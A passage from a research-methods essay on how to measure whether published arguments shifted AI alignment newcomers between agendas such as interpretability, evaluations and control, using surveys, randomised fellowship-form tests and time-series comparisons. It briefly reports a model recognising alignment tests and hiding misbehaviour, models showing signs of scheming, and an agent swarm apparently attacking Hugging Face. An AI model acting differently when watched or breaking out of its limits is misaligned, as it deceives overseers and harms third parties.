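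| First project posts by new authors | Fairly high, for people who post | 3 days to 8 weeks | Public, but somebody has to sort them |
| Grants awarded to individuals | Medium, because funders select | Several months | Mostly public |
| All posts under an agenda's tag | Low, because they include established researchers and debate | 3 days to 8 weeks | Public, with tags as they stand today |
| Headcounts and staffing estimates | Low, because employers select and existing staff dominate | A year or more | Public, but infrequent and imprecise |
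| Job advertisements | Very low, because employers write them | No predictable delay | Current ones are public; older ones need archives |

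## Asking newcomers directly, and testing a call by experiment

Applications, posts and papers record what newcomers chose, but rarely what they had read beforehand. A survey can record both for the same person. If newcomers who had read Segerie's essay left interpretability more often than those who hadn't, that would be more direct evidence of the essay's influence than a fall in the agenda's share. It still wouldn't be proof, because people who already doubt interpretability are probably more likely to read an essay attacking it.

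### What existing surveys ask

No public survey of entrants or of 80,000 Hours readers appears to ask why people chose one alignment agenda over another. Most such surveys ask why people entered the field or what a programme did for them.

In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered a MATS survey, a 46% response rate. The survey asked about their jobs and publications, and how far MATS had contributed to each. It also asked about their career plans. Mechanistic interpretability was a common interest among those staying in research. One person was considering AI governance because the field seemed short of technical knowledge. A call to leave crowded agendas could have given them that reason, but the published answer doesn't include where the idea came from. All of these alumni had joined MATS before Segerie published his essay.

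In a 2025 survey with 123 respondents, MATS asked what had made the fellowship useful. Better research or technical skill was the most common answer, with 32 mentions, but a stronger résumé, professional connections and a mentor's reference had 75 in total. Whether skill ranks first therefore depends on how the analyst groups the answers. In a survey about calls, the analyst would likewise have to decide whether to group answers such as an essay, a talk by its author and a mentor who agreed with it.

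In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its users which organisations, people or books had influenced their career plans, and which problems they thought most pressing. The published summary combines AI safety and AI policy into one problem and has no results on agendas within it. It covers only the results relevant to another organisation, so the full questionnaire may have included more, but the survey came before all four calls anyway.

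Surveys within AI safety have had other aims. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* includes a survey of 61 people about their next steps after an introductory course, which were mostly to look for a job, internship or fellowship. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop describe a survey of about 125 alignment researchers that covered demographics, personality and views on alignment.

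The most useful model is a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, which asked 329 people to name the four biggest influences on their careers without showing them a list. Asya reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Surveys can therefore detect the influence of written work, though Yudkowsky's writing includes many essays, and a single essay would be unlikely to make anyone's top four. A researcher could ask newcomers the same question about their choice of agenda.

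### Questions that reduce the errors

People misremember why they changed their minds. Someone who gave up on interpretability in spring and heard Nanda's interview in autumn may later recall the interview as the reason. Asking about plans before and after avoids much of this. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* describes a study in which Roach and Sauermann asked 854 doctoral students about their career preferences at the start of their training and again three years later, so they didn't have to rely on students near graduation to remember what they had once wanted. A fellowship could ask applicants for their preferred agenda on the form, then six months later ask for it again and ask what they had read in between.

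Some newcomers will deny that a famous researcher swayed them because they want to seem independent, while others will claim an essay they know only by reputation in order to seem well read. It helps to ask about every influence before mentioning any essay. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did this in 2020. Respondents listed anything that had mattered since their teens and picked the top four before seeing a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion groups. When they chose the three most important items from that list, organisations received about 10 percentage points more of the credit than on the other measures. Open Philanthropy wasn't sure why, but the list itself is one possible cause. A newcomer who sees Segerie's title on a list may also be more likely to name it.

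Open Philanthropy also planned to ask whether something else would have had a similar effect, and its rating scale allowed for influences that had hindered people. A survey about calls needs both features, the second because an essay can provoke someone into defending interpretability. The list could also include an invented title, to show roughly how many people claim to have read things they haven't.

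A newcomer may truthfully say that a mentor changed their mind, even if the mentor's own view had changed after reading the call. This could be common. Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, reports that on one measure from the 2020 survey, direct contact with particular people got about 30% of the credit and written content about 15%. Researchers could follow up by asking what the mentor said and whether the mentor mentioned an essay.

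Rose also warns that the survey is "primarily data about success stories", because Open Philanthropy mostly invited people whose careers looked promising. A survey about calls might similarly miss people who moved to a small agenda, found no place there and left the field. Recruitment can cause a similar bias. In the 2022 survey, 61% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as their most important influence, but 80,000 Hours had advertised the survey in its newsletter and podcast and had emailed people it had helped into jobs. The best sample would be all applicants to a fellowship, surveyed before they learned whether they were accepted.

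### One newcomer's account

A personal account can give far more detail than a survey answer. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) explains a change of direction on 30 December, 16 months after Segerie's essay and about seven months before Nanda recorded his interview. Tan had tried sparse autoencoders at a hackathon and then in the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream, with mediocre results. A search for the circuits (parts of a network that perform a particular task) behind one small model's refusals found little of interest.

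Tan gives several reasons for leaving mechanistic interpretability. The field had found few interesting circuits in language models, and its researchers couldn't agree on what a "feature" was. The most advanced AI systems were also becoming more complicated than the single networks it studied. Tan had lacked good mentoring, but thought the biggest problem was motivation, because work on basic methods held little appeal. Tan admired Owain Evans's experiments on language models and was due to start a MATS place with him in January.

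Tan does not list a call to leave among these reasons. The only critics of interpretability Tan mentions are longtime ones who were "retracting their doubts", and Tan describes feeling conflicted about leaving while others were becoming more optimistic. This makes it less likely that Tan was following a call, though people can absorb an argument and forget where they heard it.

Even this long list of reasons was incomplete. In the comments on *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, a reader doubts that the work can scale up in time if powerful AI arrives soon. Someone who appears to be Tan replies, agreeing that short timelines are "the crux", although the essay never gives them as a reason.

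The account shows that Tan left mechanistic interpretability after Segerie's call and attributed the move to poor results and personal fit. A researcher counting people who left after August 2023 would include Tan and could wrongly credit the essay. The account can't show how many others left for the same reasons, since people who stay seldom announce it. It also doesn't show whether Tan's doubts led to the application to Evans or whether the offer made it easier to leave.

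Whether Tan left interpretability is debatable, since a broad definition of the field would include the new work. Tan calls it "prosaic interpretability", but one commenter objected that the papers given as examples are hardly about models' internals. Tan accepted much of this objection but wanted to keep the word "interpretability".

### A randomised test

An argument over another survey shows why randomisation would help. *Survey of AI safety* asked people at an event about their priorities. In the comments, one reader points out that widely read memos on the organisers' reading list had promoted one of the options. Another commenter, apparently an organiser, accepts that some people had read the memos before answering but doubts that the effect was so strong. The answers can't settle this, because the attendees chose what to read.

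A fellowship could test whether a call changes which agendas applicants prefer. Just before applicants rank streams, the form would show a randomly chosen half of them a short case for neglected agendas. The other half would see an unrelated text of the same length, such as an explanation of how the programme pays its fellows. Disappointing research results or a new course would affect both halves equally, so any difference in their rankings beyond chance would come from the case for neglected agendas.

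The outcome measured should be the agenda of each applicant's first-choice stream, because many people apply to a long list of streams. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* shows that summer 2026 applicants chose from one to more than 20 streams, averaging about eight.

The size of the sample limits what the test can detect. The smallest difference it would reliably find is

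2.8 × √(2p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of applicants who would put interpretability first without the text, and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% threshold, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The table uses p = 0.5, which gives the largest margin, and MATS's counts for summer 2026.

| Applicants in the test | Smallest detectable difference | Chance of detecting a 2-point effect |
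|---|---|---|
| 804 (reached the stream stage) | 9.9 points | 9% |
| 1,059 (MATS's other count for that stage) | 8.6 points | 10% |
| 2,203 (everyone who applied) | 6.0 points | 16% |

To use all 2,203, MATS would have to ask everyone for a ranking at the start.

A realistic effect could be much smaller than 6 points. If the form only links to an essay, perhaps a fifth of the group will read it, and a tenth of those readers will switch their first choice from interpretability to something else. Interpretability's share would then fall by 2 percentage points (0.2 × 0.1). Detecting that reliably would take about 9,800 people per group, or nearly nine rounds as large as summer 2026.

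Putting the text on the form makes the test much stronger. If everybody reads it and a tenth switch, the difference is 10 percentage points, which even the 804 applicants would probably be enough to detect. But a tenth is a lot to expect, because if half of all readers would otherwise have put interpretability first, one in five of that half would have to change their minds.

This version measures the effect of reading a call, but most newcomers never read a given essay. To estimate the effect of publishing it, a researcher would multiply the result by the fraction of newcomers who came across it. That estimate assumes that people who find an essay themselves respond like people who are shown one.

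The form could also ask each applicant twice, for a tentative first choice early on and a final one after the text. If the correlation between the two answers were 0.8, adjusting for the early answer would cut the smallest detectable difference for 2,203 applicants from 6.0 points to about 3.6. However, some people may stick to their first answer to look consistent.

Applicants may also take the text as a hint about whom the fellowship wants to admit, and rank control first to improve their chances. The fellowship should therefore name the argument's outside author on the form and promise that streams won't see anyone's ranking until they have chosen their candidates.

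### Fairness, and what applicants do later

Careers organisations have run trials like this before. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes randomised trials of a one-hour advice call and a nine-week online course, though it warns that methodological problems limit what the results can show. Half the applicants for these services received nothing, to serve as a comparison group. In its review of 2020, Animal Advocacy Careers said that if it offered the service again, it would not withhold it from half the applicants.

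A fellowship's test would be less of a burden because everyone's application would still go ahead. But it could do some harm if the text persuaded someone to aim for a stream where they had little chance. To reduce that risk, the fellowship could record applicants' rankings, then show everyone both texts and let them revise their rankings before matching. Researchers would analyse the initial rankings, and the fellowship would use the final ones to match applicants. The fellowship should tell applicants in advance that part of the form varies for research, and let them opt out without affecting their chances.

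With this solution, both groups end up reading the case for neglected agendas, so comparing what they work on a year later wouldn't show the text's effect. To measure the effect after a year, the fellowship would have to withhold the text from half its applicants for that whole time. Those applicants would lose little if the argument is already public.

The later comparison matters because newcomers may change their preferences without changing what they work on. Ganguli, Gaulé and Vuletić Čugalj (2022), in *Chasing the academic dream*, told a random subset of chemistry doctoral students how many graduates from each department had found academic posts. Students had been too optimistic about their chances. The information changed their beliefs and career preferences, but had no detectable effect on the careers they went into. In a UMass Amherst account of the study, the researchers suggest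 that switching may be hard for people so far into their training, and that personal stories might work better than abstract numbers. Newcomers to alignment have usually invested less in an agenda, so they may find it easier to act on a new preference.

Stated interest can also miss people who do act. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports a follow-up with machine-learning researchers who had been interviewed about AI risk. Of the 86 contacted, 82 replied, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

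A good follow-up would contact all 2,203 applicants a year later, including those who found work elsewhere. If 60% of each group replied, the test could detect a difference of about 8 percentage points in what they were working on. MATS made only 126 offers in summer 2026, so following just the successful applicants would leave 63 people per group, and the test could detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. Researchers should compare the groups as originally assigned, whether or not people remember reading the text, because those who remember it may be the ones it persuaded.

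## Other causes that could produce the same shift

Nobody randomised who read the four published calls, so anyone studying their effect has to check what else changed at about the same time. Some of those changes push newcomers away from interpretability and could be mistaken for a response to a call, while others draw newcomers towards it and could hide a response.

### Funding

Newcomers need an income, so many will take up whichever agenda has paid positions. A 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety records about $96.7 million in itemised grants for evaluations, nearly all in 2024 and 2025, compared with $1.04 million for interpretability. Segerie had recommended benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, a form of evaluation, in August 2023. Someone who began working on evaluations in 2024 may have been responding to his advice, the funding or both.

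| Source of evaluations funding | Amount | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $36.5 million | CAD$50 million over five years |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | $19.7 million | A$29.9 million over four years |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10.0 million | 2024 |
| Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder | $10.0 million | 2025 |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million | €9.08 million |
| AI Safety Fund, run by an industry body | $9.2 million | Two rounds, in 2024 and 2025 |
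| Open Philanthropy | $1.5 million | One grant |

The real gap between evaluations and interpretability funding is probably smaller. Four government bodies account for $76 million of the evaluations money, and the dataset's creator assigned all of it to evaluations, although they may spend part of it on other agendas. Excluding those four bodies, evaluations received $20.7 million, about 20 times the interpretability figure instead of 93 times. The interpretability figure also looks too low. Arb's 2024 survey listed about $3.9 million for four lines of interpretability work in 2023 and 2024 alone, and the dataset counts Goodfire's $50 million investment round separately because investors expect a return.

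Grant lists also omit what AI laboratories spend on their own researchers and computing. Arb Research names funders for 12 of the 14 interpretability entries in its 2025 survey, and nine of those 12 list an AI company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The amounts are not public. The survey gives DeepMind's stated 2024 spending as £1.3 billion, but that figure covers the whole company and leaves out most of its costs, such as computing for the Gemini models. Grant totals therefore can't show that evaluations had more money than interpretability overall. They are more informative about newcomers who depend on grants.

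If funding explains a shift, work on evaluations should grow most where the new money is, for instance in Canada and Australia, and the growth should begin when the grants do. If newcomers heeded Segerie, they should also have moved to the alternatives he suggested that gained little funding. Doctoral students with a guaranteed stipend would be useful to study because they can follow an essay's advice but have less reason to follow grants. A researcher would need the date and recipient of each grant and each newcomer's source of income.

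Funding can also change for reasons unrelated to research. The FTX Future Fund announced about $160 million at its launch. According to the same dataset, it had paid out only $18.7 million to named AI safety recipients when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, nine months before Segerie's essay. Some people who would have worked independently in 2023 may have joined an established programme instead, which would distort the trend before his call.

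### Mentors and hiring

Hiring can change the number of places in an agenda, just as MATS's choice of mentors does. In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, a major backer of scalable oversight, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left. Fewer newcomers may have gone into scalable oversight afterwards because there were fewer jobs, which would have raised interpretability's share even if interest in it had not grown.

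Employers can also start recruiting for the recommended work before a call is published. Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, a series of posts by Nanda's team and its colleagues, includes a hiring notice for applied interpretability research that came out months before the December 2025 post. A newcomer who got one of those jobs would look like someone who had heeded the post, since the post also encouraged work on practical problems.

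The number of applicants per place can help distinguish a change in newcomers' preferences from a change in the number of places. Suppose control has 50 applicants for 10 places. If more mentors join and the places rise to 15, the ratio falls from 5 to 3.3. If a call persuades 25 more people to apply while the places stay the same, it rises to 7.5. Either change could eventually lead more people to work on control, but only the second involves a change in what newcomers want. The test works less well if applicants go where they think they can get in, because extra places will then attract extra applicants. In that case, it helps to check when mentors signed up, since a mentor who agreed to take part before a call appeared was not responding to it.

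Changes in the wider job market could also contribute to the shift. Interpretability gives people practice with large models, which is useful in ordinary machine-learning jobs. If those jobs became scarcer or less attractive, interpretability might appeal less to people who had wanted to keep that option open. The change should be largest among newcomers who also apply for engineering jobs, whether or not they read about alignment.

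### Tools, courses and coding assistants

A new tool can make one agenda much cheaper to enter. A sparse autoencoder turns a model's internal activity, a list of numbers **x**, into a longer list **c** in which most entries are zero:

**c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**)

M and **b** are values learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A second step rebuilds **x** from **c**. Researchers hope that each entry in **c** will correspond to one understandable concept. Training autoencoders for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power, and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) say in *Gemma Scope* that this requirement had limited research outside industry. They released trained autoencoders for every layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model and for selected layers of a third, with a tutorial.

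The release came in July 2024, in the middle of the window suggested earlier for testing Segerie's essay (March 2024 to February 2025). It would have drawn newcomers to interpretability when his readers were supposed to be leaving it. If the two effects were similar in size, the agenda's share would have stayed flat, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that nobody had heeded the essay.

Such tools stay in use for years. In 2025, Google released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, for all Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses it, about a year after DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. A single paper is little evidence of how many newcomers did the same, but it shows that people can advise against a line of work while releasing tools that make it easier.

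A tool should have the most influence on research into the models it covers. If Gemma Scope's autoencoders attracted newcomers, interpretability papers on Gemma should have multiplied while papers on models without released autoencoders grew much less. A call about research priorities gives nobody a reason to prefer Gemma. The total number of interpretability papers must also have risen, because some researchers may only have switched to Gemma from another model. Checking which models newcomers' papers name would be enough for a first test, and download counts would help.

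Courses have a similar effect, usually one cohort later. If ARENA added a long section on control, its graduates might choose control because they had practised it. People who taught themselves or took the course the year before would not show this change.

Coding assistants make most agendas easier to work on. Nanda gives ease of entry as one reason for interpretability's popularity, and the agenda would lose some of that advantage if an assistant made experiments in other areas just as easy to run. Assistants could also reduce the need for beginners within interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites, as part of the field's progress, investigations systematic enough for AI agents to do. Either effect would be gradual, with no break at the date of a call, and should be greatest among newcomers with little programming experience. Application forms that record programming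 experience could be used to check this.

### Research results

The disappointing results that led Nanda's team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority came out in 2025, before he recorded his interview that July. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 4,046 prompts to train probes to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to answer a request it would normally refuse). Ordinary probes on the model's internal activity were almost perfect, even on the new prompts. Probes limited to one entry from a sparse autoencoder couldn't even fit the training data. Probes using about 20 entries could, but they did distinctly worse than ordinary probes on the new prompts. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

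The team found this disheartening but would not have changed direction because of one experiment. They also had findings from several parallel projects. In one of these, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), simple methods got results similar to those of sparse autoencoders on tasks where the autoencoders had at first looked promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that paper, calls its results "substantially more negative" than those in a post a few months earlier.

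These results could have influenced the essayist and the newcomer independently. Engels, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, three of the five people who wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, later helped write the DeepMind team's call. Smith and colleagues put the evidence and the advice in one text, where they speculate that the field has over-invested in sparse autoencoders. Someone who dropped the technique after reading it may have been persuaded by the evidence, the advice or both, and we can't tell which from a count of papers.

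Where people went next may be more informative. The negative findings concern sparse autoencoders, and ordinary probes did very well in the same experiment. Newcomers who responded to the results would therefore have good reason to switch from sparse autoencoders to probes, which Nanda counts as interpretability. Those who responded to his interview should be more likely to leave for another agenda. If the results caused the shift, it should also begin before July 2025, and experienced researchers should respond at least as fast as newcomers, since they can judge an experiment for themselves. Monthly counts of preprints by technique, with first-time and experienced authors separated, would test these predictions.

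Arb's 2025 survey lists 44 papers under sparse coding, the part of interpretability that includes sparse autoencoders. None of its other 13 interpretability entries has as many. This isn't evidence that people ignored the negative findings, because many of the papers were probably under way when the findings came out, and the survey doesn't identify which papers came from newcomers.

Encouraging results can also draw newcomers to an agenda. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved on the company's existing alignment tests, mainly because the model could tell it was being tested. When researchers weakened this recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*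 presents this as a motivating example, and Nanda began his talk on the post with case studies he had found influential. A newcomer who had seen only Anthropic's work might well have chosen a similar practical project.

### Outside events

News can suddenly make an agenda seem urgent. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. The breach may have drawn people to monitoring, control and computer security regardless of any essay's advice. Nanda had recommended control a year earlier, so either the breach or that recommendation could explain a rise in control applications in autumn 2026.

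A response to the breach should start abruptly after Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. It should include many people who don't read alignment essays, such as security engineers, and favour agendas that deal with agents breaking out of their limits. The breach gives people less reason to take up other alternatives to interpretability, such as weak-to-strong generalisation. Fellowship deadlines allow a fairly clean check, because applications for MATS's summer 2026 cohort closed on 18 January, before the breach could have affected them, while any round open after mid-July could be affected. Papers are harder to interpret because the summer fellows chose their streams before the breach, but some may have changed their topic halfway through.

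Some outside changes are gradual. DeepMind's team says it changed direction partly because more capable models show signs of scheming and of recognising tests, which earlier models did not. As models change in this way, newcomers have more to study in control and model organisms each year. This would produce a steady drift towards those agendas, beginning before the calls and continuing after them. The drift should be strongest among people who work with the newest models.

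### New names for the same work

An agenda can seem to shrink when people only change what they call it. The Google DeepMind team's series of posts is now titled *GDM Interp Progress Updates*. An earlier copy had "Mech Interp" in the title but contained the same posts by the same people. In the December post, the team says its new approach is broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it doesn't particularly care what the team is called. A researcher who counted by searching for "mechanistic interpretability" could therefore miss the whole team.

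Work on an agenda can continue for years under a new name. Reward modelling, for example, means training a model to predict which answers people will prefer. In the 2026 dataset, the last event under that name is from 2017, but the work continued as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. A researcher who counted only the old name would conclude that the agenda was dying out, when it had become standard practice.

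Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) and Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* are the two entries in Arb's 2025 survey that share ten names and a staff estimate. Neither replaced the other, because both appear in the same edition, though they could be mistaken for a replacement. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)*, the index for that part of the survey's website, shows three papers under pragmatic interpretability and 19 under other interpretability, and the survey lists none of them under both.

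The two entries probably share a list of names because one was copied from the other. Only three of the ten people listed (Been Kim, Nanda and Sam Marks) co-wrote any of the papers under pragmatic interpretability, whereas nine have work under other interpretability. Arb's staff may have split one entry in two late in the process and kept the same names for both. The entry for other interpretability still includes the suggestion to "be 'pragmatic'". If the next edition merged the two entries, pragmatic interpretability would disappear from the survey even though nobody had stopped working on it. If Arb's staff instead moved the 19 papers from other interpretability into pragmatic interpretability, the latter would seem to have grown sevenfold.

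When people relabel their work, the number of papers under one agenda's name falls and the number under another's rises by a similar amount, while the authors, methods and references stay much the same. This is easy to check for experienced researchers by comparing each person's papers before and after the change, but newcomers have no earlier papers to compare. A better check for newcomers is to remove agenda names from titles and abstracts, then have someone sort the papers by what the researchers did.

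### Calls that come at a peak

Critics are most likely to complain about crowding when an agenda is unusually crowded, so its share might have fallen afterwards anyway. Suppose an agenda's share varies randomly around 30% from year to year, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and a critic publishes a call only in years when the share is above 37%. The share averages about 39% in those years and 30% in the years that follow. It therefore falls by about 9 points on average after a call, even if nobody reads it. If shares in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.5, the average fall is still 4.6 points, just under the five-point threshold suggested for Segerie's essay.

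The same shift could occur because an agenda has really peaked. When its easier problems run out, researchers start to leave, and some of them write about why. In its first progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying them further as its two main goals. By the time it published its call in December 2025, it had already spent about a year moving to other work. The team's own shift led to the call, and other groups with similar results may have been shifting too. Anyone who starts counting in December will attribute the rest of that movement to the post.

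If a decline would have happened without the call, it should begin before the call, and similar declines should follow other peaks that no critic wrote about. The baseline should therefore be several ordinary years, or a trend fitted to them, excluding the year that prompted the complaint. This is difficult in a young field because there are hardly any ordinary years to use. Sparse autoencoders, for example, had become popular only about two years before the December post.

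### Growth that a call slows down

The opposite error is to conclude that a call failed because the agenda grew. Suppose that 150 newcomers chose interpretability two years before a call, 200 the year before and 260 the year after. Suppose also that 300 would have chosen it without the call, because a company had released a new tool. The call then turned 40 people away, even though the number of newcomers rose. Comparing with the prior trend is even more misleading. A straight line from 150 through 200 predicts 250, so the call would seem to have attracted 10 people to interpretability.

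Segerie's essay could be such a case, because several things, including Gemma Scope, pushed newcomers towards interpretability soon after the essay came out. The 2026 dataset also records 24 new AI safety organisations in 2024 and seven in 2025, several of them interpretability companies and research groups. Interpretability might have grown even faster without his essay, but these records don't show that it would have.

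To detect a slowdown, a researcher needs to know how fast the agenda grew among people who had the same tools and job openings but had not come across the call. Fellowship application forms could provide this comparison if they asked applicants what they had read. If interpretability's share rose by 10 points among applicants who had not read the essay that made the call and by 4 points among those who had, that would suggest a slowdown, though people who choose to read such an essay may already have had doubts about the agenda.

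### When funders heed the call

Some of these causes can be part of a call's effect, so adjusting for all of them could hide some of that effect. Funders read about research priorities too. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists funders among its intended readers, and Coefficient Giving paid for the 2025 edition. A grant-maker who consults that edition can easily find DeepMind's December post among the critiques of reverse engineering and the team's negative findings among those of sparse coding. If a call persuades funders to make fewer interpretability grants, newcomers will move to other agendas even if none of them has read it.

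Suppose interpretability's share of newcomers falls by 6 percentage points after a call, 2 because newcomers' own preferences changed and 4 because grants changed. A researcher who adjusts for funding will find an effect of 2 points. If the funder acted because of the call, the full effect is 6 points and the adjustment removes two-thirds of it. If the funder had other reasons, 2 points is correct and the unadjusted figure is three times too high. The shares and grant totals are the same in both cases, so only evidence about the funder's reasons can show which estimate is right.

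The better figure also depends on the question. Someone asking whether newcomers themselves heeded the call needs the 2-point figure, because it leaves out people who moved for the funding. A senior researcher deciding whether to write another essay would care about the total, including the part that comes through funders. The same applies to mentors. If criticism like Segerie's was behind MATS's plan for less interpretability in summer 2024, adjusting for the number of places would remove part of that criticism's effect.

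Adjusting for funding can mislead even when the aim is to isolate newcomers' own decisions. Suppose a funder cuts interpretability grants when a call persuades it or when results disappoint. If it reads a call and still makes as many grants as before, the recent results were probably encouraging. Newcomers would have seen those results too and become keener on interpretability. Comparing years with equal funding would then make the call look weaker than it was, unless the researcher also accounted for the results.

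Researchers can partly solve this problem by dividing the money according to when and why the funder committed it. They can adjust for grants agreed before the call appeared, because the call cannot have caused them. They can probably also adjust for the Canadian and Australian budgets, which an essay on the Alignment Forum is unlikely to have influenced much. The call may or may not have influenced later grants from funders who follow the alignment debate, so it is best to report the result with and without adjusting for them. Funders could narrow the range between those two results by publishing a dated explanation, including what they had read, whenever they change how much they give to an agenda.

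## Comparison designs, and what they found in other sciences

Without a randomised test, a researcher has to estimate what newcomers would have done without the call. The estimate can come from the agenda's own past, from another agenda, or from an average of several similar topics. Researchers have used these or simpler comparisons to study prizes, grants and appeals in other sciences, and their results give some idea of how large an effect to expect.

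### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series extends the trend from before an event and measures how far later observations depart from it. For an agenda's share, the formula is

share = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

where t is time, T is the date of the call, and D is 0 before the call and 1 after it. The starting level is a, and b is the prior trend. An immediate jump at the date of the call appears in c, and a change in the slope afterwards appears in d.

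Suppose an agenda's share starts at 30% and rises one point a year, with a call in year 5. If that trend continued, the share would be 37% in year 7. If c is −2 and d is −1.5, the share in year 7 is instead 37 − 2 − (1.5 × 2) = 32%, so the estimated effect after two years is −5 points.

Subtracting T from t in the last term changes what c means. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, use t alone in that term, which makes c the gap between the two lines at time zero, long before the call. The same data would then give c = +5.5, which a careless reader could mistake for an upward jump in the share.

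Lopez Bernal and colleagues demonstrate the method on Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They used 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, ranging from 600 to 1,100. Earlier evidence suggested that the acute effects of smoke wear off quickly, so they assumed an immediate drop with no change in slope. Admissions after the ban were about 11% below the trend.

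A gradual change after a delay is more plausible for a call than a sudden jump, because readers find and act on an essay at different times. *Psychological Science* and other journals can set a date for new rules, but even published guidance takes time to affect papers. *Evaluation of reporting quality of cohort studies using real-world data* allows for this delay when studying a reporting guideline released in October 2015. It compares papers from 2013–2015 with papers from 2018–2021, leaving out 2016 and 2017 and so excluding most papers that were already under way when the guideline was released.

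An effect can also fade. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* uses a time series to distinguish between a one-off improvement that lasts, a temporary improvement, and one that continues to grow. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise choosing the expected shape of the effect before looking at the outcome.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed the share at the same time. Estimating the trend takes several observations. Suppose each year's share varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. A line fitted to two years of data predicts the share two years after the data end with a standard error of about 7.2 points, which falls to about 1.8 points with eight years of data.

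*The performance of interrupted time series designs* (van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens, 2024) gives two observations on each side of the interruption as the mathematical minimum and cites recommended minimums of six, eight and twelve. Its simulations show that detecting a jump depends mostly on sample size, while detecting a change in slope depends on the number of time points. Monthly preprints would therefore be better than annual conference papers for detecting a slow response. If the data stop in 2025, only one full year of conference papers could show a response to Segerie, so a researcher can't estimate d from them.

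Lopez Bernal and colleagues warn against using old data if the trend has since changed substantially. Papers from before chat models arrived may therefore be a poor guide to what interpretability's share would have been in 2025.

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. If interpretability's share fell by 5 points after a call and another agenda's fell by 2, the estimated effect is −3 points. The method assumes that both shares would have changed by the same amount without the call. A cause that affects both equally cancels out, but the release of Gemma Scope would not cancel out because it made only interpretability easier to enter.

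The comparison group has to be similar enough to the group being studied. *The influence of journal submission guidelines on authors' reporting of statistics* covers papers from 2013 to 2015 in *Psychological Science* and other journals. The researchers chose a more similar journal for comparison over *Clinical Psychological Science* because the latter was very young and covered a different subject. A new alignment agenda would be a poor comparison for interpretability for the same reason.

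Shares create a trap, because newcomers who leave one agenda usually join another. If interpretability falls from 40% to 35% and evaluations rise from 30% to 35%, the calculation is

(35 − 40) − (35 − 30) = −10 points

although only 5 points moved. Each person who switched counts once as a loss to interpretability and again as a gain to evaluations. The size of the error depends on where people went.

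| Destination of the 5 points | Interpretability | Evaluations | Other agendas | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to evaluations | 40% → 35% | 30% → 35% | 30% → 30% | −10 |
| Half to evaluations | 40% → 35% | 30% → 32.5% | 30% → 32.5% | −7.5 |
| None to evaluations | 40% → 35% | 30% → 30% | 30% → 35% | −5 |

If m points leave interpretability and a fraction r of them goes to the comparison agenda, the result is −(1 + r)m. A result of −10 could therefore mean that anywhere from 5 to 10 points left interpretability. Without evidence of where people went, it is best to report the whole range.

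Choosing a comparison agenda that leavers don't move into avoids the problem. Segerie recommended capability benchmarks and adversarial training, so evaluations and adversarial robustness are both bad comparisons for his essay. AI control is likewise a bad comparison for Nanda's interview.

Comparing counts instead of shares prevents growth elsewhere in the field from looking like an effect, but it doesn't remove the double-counting. A field might have 1,000 newcomers, with 400 in interpretability and 300 in evaluations, and then gain 500 more in policy. Interpretability's share would drop from 40% to 26.7% and evaluations' from 30% to 20%. Comparing the changes in shares would give an effect of −3.3 points even though nobody changed agenda, while comparing the changes in counts would correctly give zero. But if 50 people moved from interpretability to evaluations, the counts would show a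 difference of 100, because each person would be counted as both a loss for one agenda and a gain for the other.

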